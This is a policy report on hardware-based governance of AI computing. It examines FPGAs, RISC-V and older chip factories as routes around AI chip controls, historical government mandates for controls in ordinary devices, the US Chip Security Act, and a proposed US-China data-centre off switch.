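The US controls on AI chips explicitly include programmable logic, but FPGAs usually fall below the thresholds. The government scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. The Stratix 10 NX, an FPGA with built-in blocks for AI arithmetic, manages about 143 trillion 8-bit operations per second and scores 1,144. The lowest threshold is 1,600, and an H100 scores about 15,800. The AI blocks in the Stratix are fixed circuits, so a manufacturer could put controls in them. An FPGA without such blocks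 would be slower at AI but harder to control.

### RISC-V and open processor designs

Every processor has an instruction set, the list of basic commands it can execute. Intel and AMD control the one in most PCs, and Arm licenses the one in nearly all phones. A government with influence over those three companies could make them require a root of trust in every new design.

RISC-V is an instruction set that anyone can use without a licence. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2010. The standard is only a set of documents, but universities and companies also publish complete processor designs that use it. One of the fastest, XiangShan, comes from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. RISC-V International, the association that maintains the standard, makes no chips and moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020. If a government persuaded it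 to add a compulsory control to the standard, designers could keep using the earlier version.

Somebody still has to turn an open design into a product, so a regulator could put the duty to comply on the company that orders the chips, the factory that makes them or the importer that sells them. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act similarly places most of its duties on businesses that sell finished products.

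Making the factory responsible works no matter who owns the design. A US rule of January 2025 required factories to presume that any logic chip made with 16-nanometre or finer technology was a restricted AI chip. The presumption didn't apply if the designer had approval, or if the factory or an approved packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. A universal scheme could similarly require factories to check each design for an approved root of trust. This would be a lot of work, since TSMC alone made nearly 12,000 different products in 2024, but a factory would need to check each design only once before making millions of copies.

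American politicians have debated restricting RISC-V for a different reason. They worry that it could help China make processors without American technology. In October 2023 several members of Congress from both parties urged the Biden administration to act. Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted to require Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. RISC-V International objected that governments had never restricted open standards in this way. In April 2024 the Commerce Department said it was reviewing the risks.

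Such a rule would be hard to write. US export law generally doesn't cover published technology, and Chinese engineers already have the documents. The rule could also hurt hardware-enabled governance, because OpenTitan and Caliptra, the open roots of trust that Petrie and colleagues recommend for flexHEG, both use RISC-V processors.

Open designs don't have to be slow. Blackhole, an AI chip from the company Tenstorrent, uses many small RISC-V processors to direct its matrix circuits and reaches more than a third of the H100's 8-bit speed. But an open design is beyond a regulator's reach only if the factory that makes the chips is too. Tenstorrent is a known company that pays a large contract factory to make its chips, so a regulator could approach either of them.

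### Older factories

Chipmakers describe their production technology by a size in nanometres, and a smaller number means smaller transistors. The industry usually calls 28 nanometres and above "mature". Mature production lines make most microcontrollers, power chips and sensors, and they can also make the processor for a usable general-purpose computer. The Raspberry Pi 4, a small computer that can browse the web and play video, has a 28-nanometre processor.

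A regulator would have to deal with far more of these older factories than advanced ones. Ansari reports that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. SEMI, the industry's trade association, tracks more than 1,500 chip factories and production lines of all kinds, including planned ones. It projected that global capacity in 2025 would be 33.6 million wafers a month, counted as 200-millimetre wafers. Of that, 2.2 million would be for 7 nanometres and below, and 14 million for 50 nanometres and above.

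Mature factories are also spread widely across China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, the United States, Europe and South-East Asia. They make most of the 30 billion microcontrollers sold each year. The market research firm TrendForce put China's share of mature contract manufacturing at about 30% in 2023 and forecast a share of between 33% and 39% for 2027, so roughly a third is a fair estimate for 2026. If China didn't join a universal scheme, the scheme would leave out about a third of this contract capacity.

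The United States has tried to reduce its dependence on Chinese mature chips mainly through trade rules. It raised its tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50% in January 2025. From December 2027, federal agencies will also be unable to buy products that contain chips from certain Chinese companies, including SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. Neither measure requires a control mechanism inside the chip. A universal scheme could use similar import rules to keep uncontrolled chips out of participating countries, but customs officers would have to find them inside products such as toys, chargers and washing machines.

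### How these chips compare with an H100

The table compares peak speeds. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit or 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second and uses up to 700 watts. The phone figures assume 5 watts, and the RISC-V processor figures assume 64 cores that each perform 16 operations per cycle at 2 GHz. The last column shows how many H100-equivalents each source could add per year.

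| Chip | Needed to match one H100 | Speed per watt, compared with an H100 | New supply per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old RTX 5090 gaming card | 5 | 26% | None |
| Old modest phone | 990 | 14% | None |
| Alveo U250, an FPGA card from 2018 | 59 | 5% | At most about 13,000 |
| Sophgo SG2042, a RISC-V server processor | 480 | 1% | Depends on the factory |
| Titan X, a 28-nanometre graphics card from 2015 | 150 | 2% | 240,000 from one large factory |
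| Google's first TPU, a 28-nanometre AI chip from 2015 | 22 | 43% | 3.5 million from one large factory |

All of these chips except the phone and the server processor can run a modest AI model for one person. The Titan X has 12 GB of memory and reads it at 336 GB per second, so it could run a 20-billion-parameter model, compressed to 10 GB, at up to about 33 tokens a second. Another FPGA card, the Alveo U280, could run a 7-billion-parameter model at up to about 130 tokens a second. So even if every new phone and PC complied with a universal scheme, plenty of hardware outside it would remain for small uses.

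FPGAs would contribute almost nothing to frontier training. A year's supply would add an estimated 13,000 H100-equivalents, assuming that buyers spend $10 billion a year on FPGAs, which is probably too high, and spend it all on Alveo U250 cards at their launch price of about $13,000. At that rate, matching the 870,000 H100s needed for a 3 × 10^27 FLOP run would take 67 years. Old consumer devices are a poor source too, because a run that size would need tens of millions of powerful gaming cards or hundreds of millions of laptops.

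Older factories are harder to dismiss. A large one might process 50,000 wafers a month, each 300 millimetres across. At about 125 working chips the size of Google's first TPU per wafer, it would make 75 million chips a year. Google's engineers found that slow memory held that TPU to about 15% of its peak speed or less on five of six test programs. If training ran at 10% of peak speed, compared with 40% on H100s, a year's output would match about 870,000 H100s, enough for the 3 × 10^27 FLOP run.

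This is a theoretical limit. Google designed the chip only to run models, so engineers would have to adapt it for training, and nobody has connected anything like 75 million chips. That many chips would also use about 5.6 gigawatts, more than five times as much as the one-gigawatt site that Epoch AI thought could do the same run. But Google's engineers calculated that faster memory would have roughly tripled the chip's performance, and designers have learned a lot since 2015.

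A criminal group or a small company couldn't use mature factories to train a frontier model. A large state might be able to, at enormous expense, but it probably couldn't hide the power stations it would need. Aarne and Petrie propose random inspections of chip factories to check that none is secretly making AI chips. Inspecting hundreds of mature factories for every chip that lacks a root of trust would be a huge task, but it would be much easier to find a factory that had switched most of its production to a single AI chip.

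## Governments that ordered controls into ordinary devices

A universal scheme would need governments willing to order the controls and manufacturers willing to build them. Governments have tried to get controls into ordinary products since the 1980s. Of the ten attempts old enough to judge, four failed, four became law, and two went ahead because manufacturers quietly cooperated. Two newer efforts, involving age signals and 3D printers, have barely started.

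### Four that failed

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let police listen in with a court order. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it, an arrangement called key escrow. The chip encrypted each call with a temporary key and sent an encrypted copy of that key during the call, which only the chip's secret key could unlock.

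Buying a phone with the Clipper chip was voluntary, but the government hoped to create a market by making the chip an official standard and placing the first large order. According to a February 1993 memo published by EPIC, a privacy group, officials planned to buy 9,000 AT&T devices at about $1,000 each. Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip* puts the cost of the programmed chip alone at $26.

The cryptographer Matt Blaze lists the main objections in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011). Critics asked why criminals would use encryption that the government had announced it could read, who would protect the store of keys, and why companies should pay for special hardware when software could soon do the job. The government adopted the standard despite an official consultation that produced two letters in favour and 300 against, according to Skoob's description of the book *Privacy on the Line*.

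Blaze found a major vulnerability in the escrow design in 1994, which, according to an article on MacSurfer, doomed the chip. The lack of customers would probably have been enough to end the programme, which was over by 1996. In a Flickr caption to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device*, Blaze recalls that the government was the only major buyer and that most of its units sat unopened for over ten years.

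The FBI had wanted to go further and ban encryption that didn't meet the government's standard, according to *A Milestone in Encryption Control*. The study also quotes the cryptographer Phil Zimmermann, who told the Senate in 1996 that a government with the wrong technology could watch everyone who opposed it, and might be "the last government we ever elect".

A bill that Senator Ernest Hollings introduced in March 2002 came closest to a rule for all computing devices. It covered any hardware or software that could copy or retrieve copyrighted works in digital form, which meant practically every computer. Manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had a year to agree on a copy-protection standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephones, would have written one. Disney supported the bill. Intel, Microsoft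 and other technology companies opposed government mandates of this kind, as did Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill never reached a vote.

The FCC then adopted a much narrower rule in November 2003, which let broadcasters add a marker called the broadcast flag to digital television programmes. New equipment that could receive those programmes would have had to recognise the flag and stop owners from freely redistributing flagged programmes over the internet. Library associations and consumer groups sued. In May 2005, two months before the rule was due to take effect, a federal appeals court struck it down because Congress had never given the FCC power over what a device does after receiving a broadcast. Congress did not grant that power afterwards.

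In May 2009, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told PC makers that in about six weeks every new computer would have to come with Green Dam, a program that filtered websites. The ministry said the program would protect children from pornography, but it also blocked political terms. Testers reported that its nudity filter, which looked for skin tones, blocked pictures of the cartoon cat Garfield. University of Michigan researchers found that any website a user visited could exploit Green Dam's flaws to take over the PC. Chinese internet users, foreign PC makers and the US government all objected. The ministry postponed the rule the day before it was due to start, and in August it said home users would not need the program.

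Green Dam shows that a government with nearly unlimited legal power over manufacturers can still back down if it orders a bad product at short notice. No court or elected legislature stood in the ministry's way.

### Four that became law

In the late 1980s, record companies tried to keep digital tape recorders out of American shops because the machines could make perfect copies. Congress settled the dispute in 1992 with a law that the record companies and recorder manufacturers had negotiated. Every consumer digital audio recorder had to read marks in the signal that showed whether a recording was copyrighted and whether it was already a copy. The owner could copy an original CD any number of times, but the recorder would not copy those copies. Manufacturers also paid a 2% royalty on each recorder. In return, record companies could no longer sue people for copying music at home.

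The law still applies, but to very few products. Digital tape never became popular with consumers, and Congress had exempted general-purpose computers, which people were using to copy music by 1999. That year an appeals court ruled that the law didn't cover the Rio, an early MP3 player, because it took its music from a computer's hard drive.

In 1996 Congress ordered television makers to include the V-chip, which reads a rating that the broadcaster sends with each programme and blocks anything above the level a parent has chosen. All new American sets with screens of 13 inches or more have had one since January 2000. Broadcasters disliked the idea and threatened to sue, but ended up writing the ratings themselves. In a 2004 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health-policy organisation, only 15% of parents said they had ever used the V-chip.

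Also in 1996, the FCC ordered mobile operators to tell emergency services where a caller was. Operators could calculate the position from their masts or sell phones with satellite receivers. Those that chose phones had to locate 67% of calls to within 50 metres and get suitable handsets to 95% of customers by the end of 2005. Operators complained about the cost and won several delays. In 2007, the FCC fined three of them for missing the handset deadline. Since March 2022, the European Union has required smartphones to support satellite and Wi-Fi location for emergency calls.

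This is the most clearly beneficial control of the ten. The FCC estimated in 2014 that reaching callers a minute sooner could save more than 10,000 lives a year in the United States. But in 2019 the news site Motherboard reported that bounty hunters had been buying people's phone locations, including precise positions that operators were supposed to use only for emergencies.

### What the phone locks did to theft

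California passed a law in August 2014 requiring smartphones to have a lock that makes them useless to a thief, even after a reset. Phones made from July 2015 onward must offer the lock by default during setup, though owners can decline it. The mobile industry's trade association had warned that hackers might abuse such a lock. Apple and Microsoft dropped their opposition after legislators delayed the start date and removed tablets from the bill. The law generally requires a government agency to get a court order before using the locks to interrupt communications.

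Supporters credited the locks with a fall in phone theft. Consumer Reports estimated that Americans had 3.1 million phones stolen in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, a drop of about a third. The law can't have directly caused that drop, since no phone had to comply until July 2015.

Apple's own lock is a more likely cause of the fall in thefts. Apple introduced it in September 2013, when prosecutors in New York and San Francisco were pressing manufacturers to act. According to New York's attorney general, robberies of Apple products in New York City fell 19% in the first five months of 2014, compared with the same months of 2013. But robberies of all kinds fell 10%, so only about half of the drop was specific to Apple. Thefts of Samsung products rose by more than 40%, probably in part because some thieves switched to phones that were easier to resell, although Samsung's growing sales would also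 have led to more thefts.

The locks therefore seem to have worked, though less well than the headline figures suggest, and political pressure achieved much of the effect before there was a law. Thieves have since adapted, and can still sell a locked phone for parts. Police recorded about 80,000 phone thefts in London in 2024, up from about 64,000 the year before.

### Two controls without a public law

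Many colour laser printers cover each page with a pattern of yellow dots too small and faint to notice. The dots encode the printer's serial number and often the date and time of printing. Xerox developed the technique in the 1980s to reassure governments worried about people forging money on colour copiers, and other manufacturers followed. Most buyers did not know about the dots until 2004, when a Xerox researcher described the system to a magazine. A year later, digital-rights researchers decoded the dots from one Xerox model. In 2018, researchers in Dresden released software that hides the code by adding more dots. Manufacturers kept building the dots into printers after this publicity.

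Colour copiers also block the copying of many banknotes by detecting features such as a pattern of five small circles, which dozens of countries print on their money. A group of central banks supplied a different detector for image-editing software, and Adobe put it in Photoshop without announcing it. Customers found out in early 2004, when the program would not open their pictures of money. Some were annoyed, especially designers with a lawful reason to use such pictures, but Adobe kept the detector.

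Neither control is much of a burden to an honest owner. The yellow dots are more troubling because they can identify the source of any printed page, including an anonymous political leaflet.

### Age signals from January 2027

California's AB 1043, signed in October 2025, is the broadest recent law of this kind. It requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or date of birth at account setup, according to CalMatters' *AB 1043* (2025). Apps must then request the user's age bracket from the device: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. They don't receive the date of birth, and must treat the bracket as the main evidence of the user's age unless they have clear evidence that it's wrong.

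The law applies to computers as well as mobile devices, according to *AB 1856*, a 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The law requires no new hardware, so it can also cover devices people already own. Providers have until July 2027 to give existing users a way to enter an age.

California's age check is weak because the law doesn't require anyone to upload an ID or scan their face, as the IEEE Standards Association's *California's Online Age Verification Bill* points out. A child who sets up an account alone can lie about their age. This weakness probably helped the bill pass. The legislature approved it unanimously, and Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety* describes it as supported by large technology companies.

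That agreement left out volunteers who write free operating systems and have no staff to collect users' ages. An amending bill, AB 1856, exempts open-source systems and passed the Assembly 69 to 0 in August 2026 (LegiScan, *California AB1856*, 2026). EFF (2026) dropped its opposition to the amendment but still considers the original law, AB 1043, a threat to anonymity, privacy and security. As of late November, AB 1043 was due to take effect on January 1, 2027 (Alajaji, *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect*, 2026).

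Texas and Utah passed related laws in 2025 that put the main duty on app stores, which must verify ages and obtain parents' consent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Age Verification Bill Advances to Governor Newsom* (2025) gave the start dates as January 1, 2026 for Texas and May 6, 2026 for Utah. A federal judge blocked the Texas law in December 2025, about a week before it was due to start.

### Printers that would refuse to make guns

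New York went further in May 2026, with a law meant to stop 3D printers from printing gun parts. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026) reports that police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, though nobody knows how many came from printers. Under the law, software would compare each design with known gun parts, and the printer would print it only if there was no match. The law's text, *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026), also covers machines that cut objects out of solid material. It lets the state build a library of gun designs and share it with manufacturers.

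None of this is in force yet. Fabbaloo's *New York’s New 3D Printing Legislation Raises Questions About Feasibility* sets out the timetable: 90 days to convene a working group, a year for its recommendations, nine months for the state to write rules, and another year before they apply. The rules would then take effect around the middle of 2029. If the working group decides that the technology isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to write any rules until the group decides that it is.

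California followed on September 26, 2026, with AB 2047. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) notes that it applies only to new sales and exempts existing machines. The legislature had weakened the bill considerably by removing two provisions. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that earlier versions banned sales of printers without blocking technology from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable that technology in order to make guns. Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill* reported EFF's argument that this would in effect criminalise third-party open-source firmware.

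Whether the state requires blocking now depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check every quarter, starting no later than July 2027, whether ASTM has published a suitable standard. If it has, and the standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has up to two years to write its rules, and manufacturers have another year to comply. If ASTM hasn't published one by July 2029, the department can stop checking. A standard published just before that deadline might not bind manufacturers until 2032.

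Experts disagree about whether the software can work. A company that sells shape-matching software told Lieb that the method was mature and ready to use. But Rory Mir of EFF pointed out that an S-shaped wall hanger can resemble a part that turns a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a model hand drill, which looks somewhat like a gun. Bill Decker, chairman of the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that "it's not going to work", although the association supports both laws.

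Controls on 3D printers would affect far fewer devices than a universal chip scheme would. Decker estimates that the world has just over 3 million 3D printers. If each ran one job a day and the software wrongly refused one job in 1,000, owners would lose about 3,000 prints a day. Those refusals would be irritating, but they wouldn't stop anyone from using their phone.

### Why some controls survived

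The table compares the cases on five features that might explain the results. "Low cost" means the control added little to what buyers paid.

| Control | Few makers | Narrow function | Low cost | Benefit to the buyer | Secret at first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper chip | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Abandoned |
| Hollings bill | No | No | Unclear | No | No | No vote |
| Broadcast flag | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Struck down |
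| Green Dam | No | No | Yes | For some parents | No | Withdrawn for home users |
| Audio copy limits | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Law, few products covered |
| V-chip | No | Yes | Yes | For parents | No | Law, little used |
| Emergency location | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Law, widely used |
| Phone locks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Law, widely used |
| Printer dots | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | In use |
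| Banknote detection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | In use |
| Age signals | Yes | Yes | Yes | For parents | No | Due January 2027 |
| 3D-printer blocking | No | Partly | Unclear | No | No | Depends on feasibility |

The number of manufacturers only partly explains which controls succeeded. A government can negotiate more easily with five companies than with 500, which is consistent with the success of the printer dots and the phone locks. But the Clipper chip failed even though it had one designer and one main phone manufacturer, and the V-chip succeeded even though dozens of companies made televisions.

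Low cost is an even weaker explanation for which rules survived. Green Dam was free to PC buyers because the Chinese government had paid for a year's licence, and the broadcast flag would have cost very little, but both failed. The rules on audio recorders and emergency location survived, even though recorders carried a royalty and operators spent heavily on emergency location.

Benefits to the buyer help explain why people use phone locks and emergency location. They don't explain why printers add tracking dots or why copiers reject banknotes, since neither feature benefits the buyer. They also don't explain why the Clipper chip failed, because it offered buyers stronger encryption than the ordinary version of the same AT&T device.

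Printer and software companies avoided an argument at the start by keeping their controls secret. But most of the successful controls were public from the beginning, and the printer dots and banknote detectors stayed in use after the public learned about them. By then, they were already in a great many products and few owners had noticed any harm.

All six controls that lasted do one small job, and the two broadest proposals, the Hollings bill and Green Dam, both failed. A narrow function looks close to necessary for a control to last, but it isn't enough, since the Clipper chip and the broadcast flag were narrow and also failed.

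Whether manufacturers had agreed to the control explains most of the remaining pattern. Electronics companies helped negotiate the 1992 law on audio recorders, Apple had built its lock before California required one, and copier makers cooperated with central banks. Technology companies opposed the Hollings bill, and PC makers objected to Green Dam. This explanation also has an exception. Mobile operators resisted the emergency-location rule for years and still had to comply. They depended on the FCC for their radio licences, which gave it a power over them that few regulators have over the makers of ordinary devices.

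Twelve cases are too few to be conclusive, particularly as most are American and several of the features overlap. But they suggest that age signals will last, if the courts allow them, and that 3D-printer blocking will struggle. Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* predicts that manufacturers will build blocking technology into printers for every market, because New York and California are too large to ignore. Fabbaloo suggests some brands may leave New York instead.

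### What the devices had to recognise

None of these controls had to judge an arbitrary computation. Audio recorders, V-chips and copiers look for a mark that someone else deliberately added. The owner's account controls a phone lock. Printer dots, emergency location and age signals each pass on a few facts, whatever else the device is doing, and the Clipper chip supplied a key without examining the call. The Hollings bill was broad, but it was meant to protect copyrighted works, whose owners had good reason to label them.

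Of these cases, only Green Dam and the 3D-printer laws deal with material that nobody has labelled. Green Dam wrongly classified a cartoon cat as nudity. Legislators in New York and California were unsure enough about recognising gun parts that neither state's law imposes the controls if the technology isn't ready.

Recognising banned AI training on an ordinary computer would be even harder. Software can examine a whole 3D-printing file before the printer starts, but much of a PC's code is generated only while programs are running.

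## From export rules for AI chips to rules for every device

The Chip Security Act, the American rule closest to adoption, avoids this problem because it concerns where a chip is rather than what it computes. It would make companies show that the AI accelerators they export have not ended up in China or another restricted country. The Act could become law within weeks, but it would not cover phones, laptops or other household devices.

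### How the Chip Security Act took shape

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist, first wanted regulators to track accelerators and stop any without a proper export licence from starting up, according to Reuters. Eight House members from both parties introduced a weaker bill on May 15, 2025. Its main provision would have required chipmakers to include location-verification technology in chips before exporting them, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported.

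Later drafts required less of the chip itself. In July, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed audits and written certifications as alternatives to signals from the chip. An amendment filed with the committee that August still called for a mechanism that "permits location verification". By June 2026, the mechanism only had to show whether someone had illegally diverted the chip.

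The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. The vote is usually reported as 42 to 0, although Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote that day. The week before, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers.

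Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate version would probably include it and two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class accelerators to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment.

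Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on December 3, 2026, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and that leaders expected to release the defence bill within days. Both houses still have to pass the bill, and late changes are possible. A year earlier, for example, lawmakers kept another chip measure, the GAIN AI Act, out of the defence bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025).

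### What the June 2026 text requires

The fullest recent text comes from the Michigan Republican Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, and the negotiated version may differ. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for every covered chip that a company exports or moves within a foreign country. The department could accept any of these:

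- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic statements from a US-based company, or another that the department considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips
- timed signals between the chip and a trusted server
- other methods that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

The department could set different requirements for different regions and buyers, and keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. It could also waive the rules if they put American companies at too great a disadvantage.

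Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner who knew the date could hide the evidence. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, was reading the March text, but the June text has the same weakness. The June text also drops the March requirement to verify chips "to the maximum extent practicable" and calls only for checks consistent with the department's own recommendations.

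The text covers only chips that meet the export-control definition of an advanced AI chip and that their makers designed or marketed for data centres. It excludes CPUs and any chip inside the United States. Congress would therefore have to remove three limits before the law could cover an American's laptop.

The protection against kill switches is weaker than some supporters claim. *The Chip Security Act*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, says the bill "explicitly forbids" them. But the sentence it quotes only means that the bill can't be read as an order to require them. Huizenga's version likewise doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, or physical changes to hardware for checking location. Another clause preserves the department's existing enforcement powers, so a future official could argue that those powers allow a kill switch.

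The department could also require stronger mechanisms later. It would have to review the options after two years and then annually for three more, considering cost, performance and new security flaws. The requirements have no expiry date.

### The case for and against

Supporters argue that there is now more smuggling than the government can catch. FDD Action (2026), a national security lobbying group, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers took more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. It also cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips.

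In 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", while vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly sold H100s, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. But on December 3, 2026, Huang told senators that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

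The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when journalists asked about it, but other evidence supports Foster's account. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* notes that a few generalist software engineers built a location check for the H100 in weeks. A company that couldn't make signals work could use audits instead, so "infeasible" is a poor description of the bill's current text. "Untested" is fairer, since nobody has tried these checks against determined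 smugglers on a large scale.

The association also warns that "unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Companies backing the bill include GeoComply, which sells location checks and would presumably gain from it.

In August 2025, Nvidia objected publicly on security grounds, arguing that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" because hackers could also use them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). This is a strong argument against an off switch but a weaker one against location checks. A location check in which the chip signs a random number gives nobody the power to stop the chip, although any extra software that answers outside messages could contain a flaw.

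### China and the H20

Nvidia faced pressure from Beijing as well as Washington. On July 31, 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia announced that it would resume selling the H20 in China, the country's cybersecurity regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had back doors. The American Bazaar attributes the summons to American calls for security checks in chips. Chinese officials also warned Nvidia against adding tracking features, according to Vietnam Star. They then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia asked suppliers to pause production.

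The dispute supports the industry's warning about trust, because China reacted to a bill that hadn't reached a committee vote. But China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so it is hard to know how much the security concerns mattered. China also opposes the wider package, and in July 2026 it denounced the three measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

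A universal scheme would expose many more products to this suspicion. In 2023 the same Chinese regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, even though memory chips can't run programs. If every American phone and laptop had to report to a government agency, other countries would have a much better reason to ban them.

### A threshold that ordinary chips outgrow

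If the export threshold never changed, ordinary chips would eventually reach it. Under the main US definition, a chip counts as an advanced AI chip if it scores at least 4,800 on the government's arithmetic measure. A PC chip that just meets Microsoft's Copilot+ requirement scores 320, assuming 8-bit operations. If the scores of such chips rose 35% a year, they would reach 4,800 in about nine years.

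For this to happen, the government would have to keep the threshold unchanged for nine years and drop the condition about data centres. Manufacturers would probably prevent that. In 1999, US export limits on powerful computers covered Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop. Apple ran an advertisement showing the computer surrounded by tanks, and a higher limit took effect early the next year.

Evasion is more likely than neglect to widen the rules. After Nvidia designed chips to get around the 2022 export controls, the government rewrote the controls, and the new threshold caught the RTX 4090, a gaming card that scores about 5,300. If smugglers switched to gaming cards to avoid location checks, Congress would have a reason to drop the data-centre condition. That would extend the rules to the best gaming cards, but smuggling would give Congress little reason to include phones and cheap laptops, which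 smugglers have little use for.

### Security hardware that people already own

Most new phones and PCs already have a root of trust, so a government could start with the checks that companies run today, without requiring new chips. It could order Apple, Google and Microsoft to share the results, or require banks and internet services to refuse devices that fail them.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence shows how quickly a voluntary tool can become compulsory. A year after introducing it, while Congress was investigating the company, Nvidia made it mandatory for foreign firms that rent out its chips. The tool's records feed audits by the Commerce Department, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. No law required either the mandate or this use of the records.

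Companies can also refuse to help. In 2016 the FBI got a court order for Apple to write software that would help it unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple fought the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether the government could compel that kind of help. With companies' help, existing hardware could support a register of devices fairly soon, but not a ban on training AI at home.

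### A disaster

Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A similar rush to control ordinary computers would need a disaster that people blamed on those computers, such as an epidemic caused by a pathogen designed with an AI model on a gaming PC. Officials would also need a finished scheme to adopt, because nobody could design one in six weeks.

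So far, governments alarmed about AI have put pressure on AI companies. Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes Canada's response after a mass shooter killed eight people there in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police, and Canada's AI minister summoned the company's executives to discuss when it should report users. The US government's temporary ban on Fable also targeted a single company's model.

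That approach would fail if the dangerous model were already on millions of home computers, because there would be no company to summon. Demands for controls on devices would then be much stronger. But redesigned chips would take years to have much effect, because people would keep using their old devices. A government that wanted results within weeks would be more likely to block downloads and search suspects' homes.

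### An agreement between the United States and China

Plan A would eventually put software in data-centre chips that lets either the American or the Chinese government halt them at any time. Other countries would get a share of computing power in return for joining. Such a deal would affect consumer devices only if the two governments agreed, most other chipmaking countries joined, and production of consumer hardware grew fast enough to trigger Plan A's cap or redesign.

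China's participation would bring in its many mature chip factories, which American law has little power over. But the H20 dispute is a discouraging precedent, because China objected to the mere possibility that an American chip could report its location. Plan A would require China to accept an American off switch. A formal treaty would also need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

Plan A limits the shared off switch to data centres. Extending it to household devices would be very hard to defend, since the US and Chinese governments could then each turn off every phone in the other country without the other's consent.

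### The panopticon dispute

Critics called Plan A a "global panopticon", after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. Alexander, a psychiatrist, replies that the United States already regulates addictive medicines such as Xanax in much the same way. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, submit to inspections and protect their stock from theft. Pharmacies also enter each sale in a database that doctors can check. Under Plan A, chip factories, data centres and companies that buy AI chips would register and submit to inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell the chips.

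The medicine rules cause paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs only about $14. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory burden among American industries to the 95th. Alexander also points out that the Trump administration imposed several similar rules in January 2026, including identity checks on chip buyers and their customers, and that none of Plan A's critics seem to have complained about them.

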